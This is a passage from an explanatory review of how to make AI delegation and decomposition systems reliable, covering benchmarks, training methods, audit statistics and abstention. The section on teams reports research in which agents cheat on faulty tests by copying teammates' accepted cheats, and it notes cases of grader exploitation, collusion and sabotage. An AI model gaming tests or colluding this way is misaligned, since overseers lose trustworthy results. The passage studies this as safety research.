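*PerspectiveGap* (Sun, Ren and colleagues, 2026) tested 33 commercial models on writing prompts for submodels. Each of its 110 scenarios lists two to six roles and 7 to 13 pieces of information in random order. One scenario has a theorist and a coder, a reviewer for each, and a dispatcher who alternates between the two sides. The tested model must give each role exactly the pieces it needs. One piece in each scenario is a distractor, such as advice on using tags in prompts, which could help the lead model but is useless to any submodel.

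Every scenario comes in two formats. In one, the model only lists which pieces each role should get. In the other, it writes the prompts, and a program searches them for distinctive phrases from each piece. The program's results matched human labels in 712 of 716 test cases. A model passes a scenario only if it gives each role everything it needs and nothing else.

| Model | Passed, listing pieces | Passed, writing prompts | Combined | Needed pieces included | Unneeded pieces per scenario |
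|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 55.5% | 68.6% | 62.0% | 96.2% | 0.49 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 37.3% | 26.8% | 32.0% | 95.8% | 0.88 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 38.6% | 24.1% | 31.4% | 95.6% | 0.40 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 20.0% | 23.6% | 21.8% | 63.8% | 0.25 |
| Average of all 33 | 18.6% | 15.8% | 17.2% | 84.6% | 2.18 |

The last two columns, which are for the listing format, show that models fail in different ways. Gemini 3.1 Pro rarely included anything unnecessary, but it left out more than a third of what the roles needed. GPT-5.6 Sol left out very little but passed on the distractor about once per scenario. It scored 35.7% overall, well below the older GPT-5.5. Claude Opus 4.8 is strong at programming but scored only 13.9%, so a developer can't assume that a good coding model will also delegate well.

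A single mistake fails a scenario, so the pass rates are low compared with the share of needed pieces included. The scores imply that a typical scenario calls for about 13 correct placements. In the listing format, GPT-5.5 averaged about one omission and one unneeded inclusion for every two scenarios, and these errors caused it to fail 44.5% of scenarios.

Shared background was especially easy to lose, perhaps because it doesn't clearly belong to any one role. Depending on how the roles were arranged, models left it out for 12% to 39% of the roles that produce work and 17% to 45% of those that review it. A reviewer without the background may be unable to tell whether the work is right, even if the prompt is tidy.

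Unneeded information can do worse than clutter a prompt. If the lead model copies a reviewer's private tests into the coder's prompt, the coder can write a program that passes those tests without solving the problem. Models also gave instructions at the wrong time, such as by putting the instruction to read a file inside that file, where the submodel would find it only after opening it.

Standard remedies helped only in some cases. Giving Gemini 3.5 Flash one worked example raised its pass rate by 80 percentage points on scenarios with two roles but made little or no difference on those with five. Asking three small models to list each role's needs first didn't raise their pass rates.

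Sun and colleagues scored the prompts without running submodels on them, so their results don't show how many of these mistakes would have led to wrong answers. They also decided themselves which pieces each role needs, and other engineers might sometimes disagree.

Ruan and colleagues tested the effect of context by running their system on 50 tasks from GAIA, a set of real-world questions that require web searches and work with files, and varying only the context that submodels received. The system solved 86% of the tasks when submodels got the instruction alone, 84% when they also got everything the lead model had seen, and 96% when the lead model selected what to pass on. The scores for the three difficulty levels add up to slightly different totals of 42, 42 and 46 tasks, or 84%, 84% and 92%. By either count, passing on everything was no better than giving the instruction alone, and the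 system solved at least four more tasks when the lead model selected the context. With only 50 tasks, the size of that benefit is uncertain.

### Training models to divide the work

Developers can train the lead model to delegate better. Nielsen and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train the Conductor, a 7-billion-parameter model, on 960 problems in mathematics, coding and general reasoning. It could plan up to five steps and choose among seven workers, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Its reward depended only on whether the plan had the right format and the final answer was correct.

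The Conductor changed the subtasks it wrote during training, while the workers stayed the same. Early on, it wrote sensible subtasks but rarely had workers check one another. Later it assigned some workers to plan, others to verify, and others to refine earlier answers. If a developer had measured the workers' error rates on the early subtasks, those subtasks would have come from a different distribution than the ones the workers received by the end of training.

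On new questions from the four sources used in training, the Conductor beat the best single model on each test by 0.4 to 2.6 percentage points. On three tests it had not trained for, it won by 0.4 to 2.7 points. The similar margins are good evidence that its planning skill carried over to new tests. But those three tests covered competition mathematics, coding and graduate-level science, which are close to the training subjects, and the workers were already strong in all of them. The scores don't measure how the system would do on work unfamiliar to both the Conductor and its workers.

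Ruan and colleagues trained a lead model on one collection of tasks and tested it on another. They recorded Gemini 3 Flash delegating work on about 2,000 runs from a collection called TaskCraft, and trained Qwen3-8B to imitate it. The submodel was always an untrained Gemini 3 Flash. On the 165 GAIA questions, the result depended heavily on which model wrote its tasks:

| Lead model | GAIA questions solved |
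|---|---|
| None (Gemini 3 Flash works alone) | 49.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 57.0% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained on TaskCraft | 68.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 80.0% |

The submodel's abilities were the same in every row, but its success can't be attributed entirely to better-written subtasks, because the trained Qwen3-8B also delegated more often. It made 56% more attempts than the untrained version, and the average cost per question rose from $0.36 to $0.68. Ruan and colleagues did not report how often Gemini 3 Flash completed a subtask correctly, a figure that would have helped separate the two effects.

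A third approach is to train the submodels on the subtasks. *ProST* (2025) does this for AppWorld, a simulation of everyday apps such as Gmail, Spotify and Venmo. One small model plans the subtasks, a second writes code to carry them out, and a third gives feedback when the code fails. After standard training, the models made more errors on subtasks in the middle of a task than on the first and last ones. ProST therefore starts training with a few subtasks from each task and adds more in their natural order until the final round covers the whole task.

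The researchers tested the models on ordinary tasks and on a challenge set whose tasks each used at least one app absent from training. The table shows the share of tasks completed by models with about 14 billion parameters.

| System | Qwen2.5-Coder, ordinary | Qwen2.5-Coder, challenge | Phi-4, ordinary | Phi-4, challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single model, trained | 34.5% | 16.8% | 32.1% | 14.1% |
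| Team, untrained | 20.2% | 10.1% | 30.9% | 12.2% |
| Team, standard training | 35.7% | 13.7% | 34.5% | 12.5% |
| Team, ProST | 42.3% | 14.1% | 46.4% | 17.8% |

For Qwen2.5-Coder, ProST more than doubled the team's score on ordinary tasks but raised it by only about 40% on the challenge set, where a single trained model did better. For Phi-4, it raised the score by about half on both. Training on subtasks can help with unfamiliar apps, but how much it helps depends on the model. All the scores were much lower on the challenge set, though unfamiliarity may not explain the whole drop, because the challenge tasks also required more calls to the apps.

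The subtasks used in training also differed from those in the finished system. Claude 3.7 Sonnet created the training subtasks by rewriting a single agent's records as conversations between the three roles, while a much smaller planner wrote the subtasks in the finished system. Training the planner on the same conversations should have narrowed the gap, but unlike in *From Delegation to Coordination*, the planner and the model that received its subtasks were never trained together.

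*ProST* is unusual in reporting errors for individual subtasks. Its method led to fewer errors than standard training at most positions in a task. However, the researchers counted only error messages from the apps, so a subtask that returned the wrong result without triggering a message counted as correct. They also included only tasks that the agents eventually completed, which leaves out the runs where subtask errors did the most damage.

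### Good behavior alone, bad behavior in a team

A change in a submodel's input can also affect whether it follows its instructions. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave AI agents programming problems with a faulty visible test that correct code would always fail. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass that test, but an honest agent could submit correct code or report the test.

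GPT-5.6 Luna cheated 7% of the time when working alone. Vaid then put agents in teams that shared a record of everyone's submitted code, marked as accepted or rejected. Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Both groups had the same model and the same rule against cheating.

The test of the single agent did not predict this because it contained no accepted cheats. Those inputs had zero probability in validation, so under the density-ratio bound, the 7% figure placed no limit on how the agent would respond to them. A team's cheating rate depends on how common such inputs are. If 10% of agents saw an accepted cheat and the rest saw only honest work, the rates above would give an average of 13%. If half saw one, the average would be 49%. Each accepted cheat also enters the record, where other agents can see it, so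 these inputs become more common as the team works.

Vaid explains the copying in two ways: an accepted cheat may act as permission, and it shows the agent a method that works. Permission seems to matter, because a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut copying from 96% to 68%. The method evidently matters too, because many agents copied cheats even when the record marked them as rejected. When an AI reviewer rejected nearly every cheat, 34% of the agents that saw one still cheated.

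Part of the effect also occurred in agents working alone. In the first round, when the shared record was empty, 33% of team agents cheated. Vaid traced this to a sentence in the team instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. When single agents received the same sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents that didn't receive it. A developer could have found this problem by testing one agent, but only with the team's exact instructions.

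When Vaid presented the same cheat as the agent's own earlier attempt, 72 of 84 agents copied it, compared with all 84 when it came from a teammate. So self-conditioning, the tendency of models to repeat their own errors, can't fully explain the results.

The cheating also carried over to new problems. After seeing an accepted cheat on one problem, 70% of agents cheated on a second problem whose record was empty, compared with 32% of agents whose first record had also been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's written notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. Passing on only notes can drop context that a submodel needs, but here it also seems to have blocked most of the bad influence.

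Warnings from honest teammates reduced cheating, especially early on. After a warning, 20% of agents cheated if the record had not yet labeled the cheat as accepted, compared with 82% if it had. In another experiment, one cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat when there was no warning, 12 when there was one, and 2 when there were two.

The models differed widely. With one accepted cheat in the record, GPT-4.1 cheated 86% of the time, up from 9% with none, and GPT-5.6 Terra cheated 58% of the time, up from 17%. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Mawer (2026), in *Do AI Coding Agents Cheat on Tests?*, found something similar in a small trial of Claude Code. None of the 200 runs copied an approved cheat planted in the code, though none removed it either. But Vaid cites a study in which an earlier Claude model, Opus 4.7,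 copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5, so the ranking may depend on the setting.

Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task involved programming with one faulty test, so the results don't show how often a cheat would appear and spread in ordinary work. A cheat can also appear and spread without being planted. *DeepMind's agents cheated. Then other agents told on them* (Constantin, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind study in which one of 100 agents working on mathematical proofs found a flaw in the grader, and the trick spread to other agents through a shared library.

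In experiments on groups of Claude agents, Anthropic found coordination failures, collusion and sabotage, and it warns that harmless quirks in single agents might add up to serious problems in a group. Vaid recommends that tests of leading models let agents see one another's graded work. Test designers would still have to choose what that work looks like, and an agent that behaves well among honest teammates may not do so after the first successful cheat.

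## How can reliability be re-established on the subquestions actually asked?

Developers can't always predict what a decomposer will ask, but they can log every subquestion and its answer once the system is running. The logged subquestions are a sample from the distribution the answerer faces, so developers can use them to measure its error rate or to train it.

### Checking a random sample

A developer can audit the log by drawing answers at random and having a reviewer check each one. If the true error rate is p, the chance of finding no errors in n independent checks is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. That chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so a developer who finds no errors can be 95% confident that the error rate is below 3/n. Medical researchers use this "rule of three" to estimate the highest plausible risk of a side effect that no patient in a trial has had.

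To hold a system with 30 subquestions to a 3% error rate, the developer needs an error rate of at most 0.1% per subquestion, which takes about 3,000 checks without an error. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, puts the exact number at 2,995. A single error raises the limit noticeably:

| Subanswers checked | Errors found | Highest error rate per subquestion | Highest error rate for 30 subquestions |
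|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0 | 1% | 30% |
| 3,000 | 0 | 0.1% | 3% |
| 3,000 | 1 | 0.16% | 4.7% |
| 3,000 | 3 | 0.26% | 7.8% |

An answerer's true error rate must be well below the developer's limit for it to pass reliably. At 0.05%, half the limit, it has only a 22% chance of completing 3,000 checks without an error. At 0.01%, the chance is 74%.

The limit also depends on the reviewer's accuracy. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, advises readers of a study that found no adverse effects to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for them. If a reviewer notices only a share s of the wrong answers, the limit becomes 3/(s × n). If the reviewer misses half of them, the limit for the 30-subquestion system doubles to 6%.

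Subanswers from the same run are often wrong together, so they provide less information than the same number from separate runs. The formula that discounts correlated votes applies here too, and Kaur uses it for test prompts written from a shared template. With 30 answers per run and a correlation of 0.1, 3,000 checks provide about as much information as 770 independent ones.

The developer can avoid this problem by drawing each subanswer from a different run. Alternatively, the reviewer can check all 30 subanswers in each of 100 randomly chosen runs and count faulty runs instead of faulty answers. If none of the 100 runs contains an error, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 3% on the share of faulty runs, no matter how the errors cluster. This also takes 3,000 checks, and a reviewer who reads a whole run may notice that a subquestion is missing.

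A developer who has only a separate limit on each step's failure rate can add the limits up, but the total overstates the chance that any step fails when errors coincide. *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (2026) corrects an easy mistake in lowering this total, which is to subtract the overlap between every pair of steps. The corrected method subtracts overlaps only for pairs that link all the steps without forming a loop. If three steps each fail 1% of the time and always fail together, the sum is 3%, but the true rate is 1%. Subtracting the overlaps for all three pairs gives 0%, while the corrected method subtracts only two and gives 1%.

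Multiplying the success rates of the steps can mislead in a similar way. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) tested two models on ALFWorld, a simulation of household tasks. For runs of more than a few steps, the product underestimated the chance that every step so far had succeeded. Only steps that follow correct answers matter, so a reviewer can check each run in order and stop at the first mistake.

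An audit's results hold only for the decomposer that wrote the subquestions and the mix of top-level questions users were asking. The developer therefore has to repeat the audit whenever the decomposer changes, even if the answerer stays the same. It also helps to select answers for review at random after the model has given them, so that the model can't behave differently on the ones that will be checked.

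### Cheaper audits and old test results

At two minutes per check, 3,000 checks take 100 hours. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) reduces the human work by having a language model judge most of the answers. People label a small sample to estimate how often the judge catches wrong answers and how often it wrongly flags right ones. The method then adjusts the pass mark for the judge's mistakes and for the uncertainty about how common they are. One illustration uses 100 human labels and 10,000 model verdicts to test whether a failure rate is below 25%. If the judge is accurate enough, the combined test recognizes good models more reliably than a test using the human labels alone.

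The method is much less useful for a limit of 0.1%. Suppose the judge catches 90% of wrong answers and flags 1% of right ones. It will flag 1% of the answers from a flawless answerer and 1.09% of those from an answerer with a 0.1% error rate. The developer would need about 34,000 human labels to measure the judge precisely enough for the flawless answerer to have even a 50% chance of passing. Without the judge, 3,000 labels would be enough.

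It may be better to have people check only the answers that the judge flags. With the same judge, 3,333 answers from a flawless answerer would produce about 33 flags. If people found only false alarms among them, the upper limit on the error rate would be 3/(0.9 × 3,333), or 0.1%. This assumes that the judge still catches 90% of errors on the new subquestions. But accurate models often make the same mistakes, so a judge could miss the errors that the answerer tends to make.

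*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) found that most statistical corrections for a judge's mistakes become biased when the share of right answers changes. A correction based on the judge's two error rates stays unbiased if those rates don't change. Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, recommend using a small set of trusted labels to check the judge in each new setting. In their experiment, which used GPT-5 to supply the trusted labels, a judge calibrated on one chatbot's answers remained accurate on average for three others but not for a deliberately unhelpful one, and the check detected this failure.

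Reweighting old test results by the density ratio requires no new labels. According to *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026), the method works only if the shift is purely covariate and the old test covers every kind of question the system now asks.

Reweighting is also limited when the test contains few of the questions that the scaffold asks most. In a test of 3,000 permutation questions with uniformly drawn exponents, only about 97 have an exponent of 2 or 3, yet such questions make up more than half of the scaffold's calls. Even if the answerer gets all 97 right, its error rate on such questions could still be 3%. Reweighting gives the 97 results more influence but adds no information about these questions.

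Standard diagnostics can fail to reveal such gaps. Landesberg and Narayan reweighted one chatbot's old answers to compare other chatbots. They adjusted the weights until the effective sample size, which falls when a few examples carry most of the weight, exceeded 80%. This method still ranked pairs of chatbots correctly only 47% of the time, about as well as guessing, while scoring fresh answers with the calibrated judge ranked them correctly 94% of the time. The old logs contained few answers typical of the other chatbots, and the effective sample size can't detect this because it only measures how evenly the weights are spread across the logged answers.

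### Training on the system's own questions

Developers can reduce the error rate that an audit measures by training the answerer on the logged subquestions. The theory behind this comes from imitation learning, in which a learner copies an expert's decisions, for example in steering a car. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) explains why training on recordings of the expert isn't enough.

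Suppose the learner errs at rate ε in the situations the expert encounters, and a task has T steps. The learner's first mistake may put the car somewhere the expert never drove, such as the edge of the road. The learner has no training there, so it may get every remaining step wrong. Each of the T steps has a chance ε of starting a run of up to T mistakes, so the expected number of mistakes can reach T<sup>2</sup>ε. With 30 steps and an error rate of 0.1%, that is 0.9 mistakes per task, compared with 0.03 if the error rate stayed constant.

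Their method, DAgger (short for dataset aggregation), works as follows:

1. Record the expert performing the task, and train the learner on the recordings.
2. Let the learner perform the task, and record every situation it reaches.
3. Ask the expert what to do in each of those situations.
4. Add these corrections to all the earlier data, train again and return to step 2.
5. After enough rounds, keep the version that does best in validation.

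Under certain conditions, the expected extra cost falls from T<sup>2</sup>ε to about u × T × ε, plus a constant, where u is the most that one wrong decision can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the expert can get the car back on the road within a few steps, u is small and the extra cost grows only in proportion to T. But u can be as large as T when one mistake ruins everything that follows, and then the method may not help.

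The guarantee also requires an expert who can give the right decision in any situation the learner reaches. ε is now the error rate of the best single model on all the situations collected, which may be higher than the original rate because the model has more to learn. The number of training rounds must grow roughly in proportion to u × T. Finally, the proof assumes a strongly convex loss function, which makes training mathematically well behaved. The loss function of a large neural network generally isn't strongly convex.

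For an answerer, a situation is a subquestion together with any earlier answers in it, and the expert is whoever supplies the right subanswer. This training can help with unfamiliar topics and wording from the first subquestion onwards. Its protection against compounding errors matters mainly in systems that can recover from a wrong subanswer. If one wrong subanswer always makes the result wrong, as in the permutation task, preventing later mistakes in the same run doesn't correct it.

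Several training methods used with decomposition resemble DAgger but lack either its training on the learner's own situations or its reliable expert. *ProST* trained its models on rewritten records of another agent's work, which are closer to the expert's situations than to the learner's. The online training in the debate safety case uses the system's own questions, but with a fallible judge in place of the expert. In amplification, H supplies the corrections with the help of X's answers, so X's mistakes can end up in the data meant to correct them.

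Training on the logged questions also makes them useless for a later audit, because the model may have memorized the corrections. The developer has to keep some questions out of training or collect new ones.

### Who can judge the subanswers?

Both auditing and DAgger need someone who knows whether a subanswer is right. This is easiest at the bottom of the tree, where a reviewer can look up municipal bond rates in minutes. At the top, the outcome sometimes shows whether an answer was right, for instance when a forecast comes true or a program passes its tests, but a city may wait ten years to learn which transit design was better.

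Questions in the middle of the tree often can't be looked up or checked against later events. One example is "Decide how to trade off immediate costs against distant costs". To check an answer to it fully, a reviewer has to redo all the work below that question in the tree.

The reviewer can instead take the answers below as given and check only whether this answer follows from them. If the lowest answers are right and every other answer follows from those beneath it, the top-level answer is right too. But the reviewer also has to check at each step whether the decomposer left anything out. A reviewer who sees construction and interest costs must notice that maintenance is missing, which takes some understanding of the whole problem. Reviewers' judgments may also become less consistent higher in the tree, as they seemed to in the book-summary experiment.

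For some subquestions, no available reviewer can tell whether the answer is correct. In the RSA-2048 example, nobody can tell which interval contains the factor. A reviewer who passes every plausible-looking claim catches none of the relevant errors, so s is zero and no number of clean checks would establish a limit.

### Asking only what the answerer can handle

Developers can also keep the answerer unchanged and train the decomposer to ask questions that suit it. Khot, Khashabi and colleagues (2020) did this in *Text Modular Networks* with two existing answerers: a calculator and a model trained on SQuAD, a large set of factual questions about paragraphs of text. They first trained another model to write SQuAD-style questions from a paragraph, an answer and some suggested words.

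One of the harder questions was how many years it took the services sector to rebound. The paragraph said the sector shrank in 2002 and rebounded in 2003, and the known answer was 1. A program looked there for two numbers that differed by 1. The question-writing model then produced a SQuAD-style question for each number, such as "When did the services sector start to take a dip?" The researchers discarded any question that the SQuAD model didn't answer with the expected year. They trained the decomposer on the remaining examples to choose what to ask next and which answerer to send it to.

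On DROP, a test of reasoning about numbers, the finished system (ModularQA) scored 3.7 points lower than a leading model built for that test. It scored 2 points higher than that model when both had little training data, and 7 points higher on a test of robustness. But it could handle only five kinds of question, such as comparing two quantities or finding the difference between them. A decomposer that asks only what its answerers can handle has no good way to split a question that requires something they can't do.

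This training should make completely unfamiliar subquestions rarer, but it doesn't control how often the decomposer asks each kind of familiar one. The decomposer could still favor the SQuAD-style questions that the answerer gets wrong. The filter removed such questions only from the training examples, where the researchers already had an expected answer. The 2026 solver-aware decomposer for programming tasks similarly adapts its subgoals to what a particular solver can do.

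A related approach is to choose steps whose results a program can check. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) studies tasks whose steps each have an accept-or-reject test, and shows that reliability depends on the error rate among accepted results. Suppose the answerer is wrong 1% of the time, and a test accepts 95% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones. Only about 0.05% of accepted answers are then wrong, which is low enough to keep a 30-step system's failure rate below 3%. The system has to retry rejected steps, and the test's own error rates must hold for the new subquestions. A proof checker such as Lean keeps its error rates on new subquestions, but a language model acting as the test may not.

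### Letting the answerer decline

An answerer that recognized unfamiliar or incomplete subquestions could decline them, and the decomposer could then add context, try another split or ask a person. Models still do this unreliably. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks. The tasks in each pair differ in a single detail, such as a missing piece of information or a conflict in the evidence, and the agent should carry out one and refuse or ask for clarification on the other. A pair counts only if the agent handles both tasks correctly, so an agent that always acted or always declined would score zero. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, with 59.5% of pairs correct, and 13 of the 17 models scored below 50%.

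Skill at completing tasks was largely unrelated to skill at declining them. Some agents also noticed the problem too late, including one that canceled a flight before reporting that it couldn't make the new booking. The models included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, so the newest ones may do better. However, the tasks were complete user requests, and a subquestion that has lost its context may be harder to recognize as incomplete.

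*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) came closer to testing this by deleting everything before the final question in mathematics and science problems. Across all 20 datasets, training for reasoning reduced appropriate abstention by an average of 24% in the two models compared, and giving those models more room to reason generally made abstention worse. The models often invented the missing information, sometimes after expressing uncertainty in their reasoning. These models are much older than today's, but *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) also found that reasoning models contain an internal signal that a problem has no solution, which their answers don't state. A developer might be able to use that signal even when the written answer sounds confident.

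When a task is split into many subquestions, even a low rate of declining leaves many runs incomplete. If an answerer independently declines 2% of its subquestions, 45% of runs with 30 subquestions will have at least one unanswered. Developers therefore need to limit the error rate among the answers given and keep the share of questions answered above some minimum.

After a distribution shift, it is hard for a system to stay accurate and still answer most requests. *Available Guardrails* (2026) tested a system for classifying user requests that declined when it was unsure. When 30% of requests were outside its scope, a rule for declining that had been set on the old mix of requests left the system right on only 75.3% of those it answered. Exact reweighting for the new mix raised this to 93.5%, but the system then answered just 45.5% of requests. Reweighting couldn't help when the right answers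 changed but the requests didn't. Random monitoring was slow to detect such changes, and 2,000 checks detected a 2.5% shift only 11.3% of the time.

*Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses* (2026) used easy questions to set the thresholds of a filter for false medical claims, then applied the filter to hard questions. The filter missed its target for some groups of claims. Estimating the density ratios brought the results closer to the target, and the filter still kept a similar share of claims.

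Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *Certify or Refuse*, prove that knowing only an upper limit on the density ratio isn't enough to guarantee both a low error rate and a minimum share of questions answered, however large the samples. The developer needs the ratios themselves or some further assumption about how the questions have shifted. Out of 1,024 simulated settings, their method could guarantee both in 583 when it had the exact ratios, but in only 8 when it had to estimate them. None of these guarantees turned out to be false. The method gave no guarantee when they tried to carry one over from SQuAD's questions about Wikipedia to questions about news articles.

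### Estimating failures too rare to sample

Audits become impractical for very rare failures. Kaur calculates that ruling out a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 would take almost 300,000 checks without a failure. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit founded by Christiano, wants to estimate such rates from a model's internal workings, without having to find an input that makes it fail.

ARC's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* describes the problem in terms of a model, a distribution of inputs and a detector that recognizes catastrophic outputs. Suppose the detector goes off only when 20 internal features of the output are extreme at once. If each is extreme 1% of the time and they are independent, the chance of a catastrophe is (1/100)<sup>20</sup>, or 10<sup>−40</sup>. No practical number of samples would reveal such an event, but someone who understood the features could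 still calculate its probability.

One of ARC's methods approximates the activity in each layer of the network with a multidimensional bell curve. It starts with the distribution of inputs and calculates the best-fitting curve for each layer in turn, up to the detector's output. The approximation can be inaccurate if features are related in ways the curves don't capture. In ARC's experiments at the time, its methods did no better than importance sampling, which draws more of the inputs likely to cause failures and then corrects for the oversampling.

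In a later post, a researcher at ARC reports an algorithm that beats random sampling at estimating the average output of simple networks with random weights. A trained model has structure that random weights lack, and ARC hopes to record this structure as it forms during training and use it to correct the estimate. The researcher writes that ARC doesn't yet fully understand any non-trivial example of this.

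In a decomposition system, the inputs would be the subquestions. ARC is willing to learn the input distribution from samples because nobody has optimized the outside world to fool an observer, whereas training might optimize a model to do so. This reasoning applies less well to a log of subquestions, because a trained decomposer or debater wrote them and may have learned to pick the questions that cause failures. ARC would then have to analyze that model too. The approach also needs a detector for bad outputs. It might recognize a plan to build a weapon, but to recognize a wrong interest rate it would need the correct rate.
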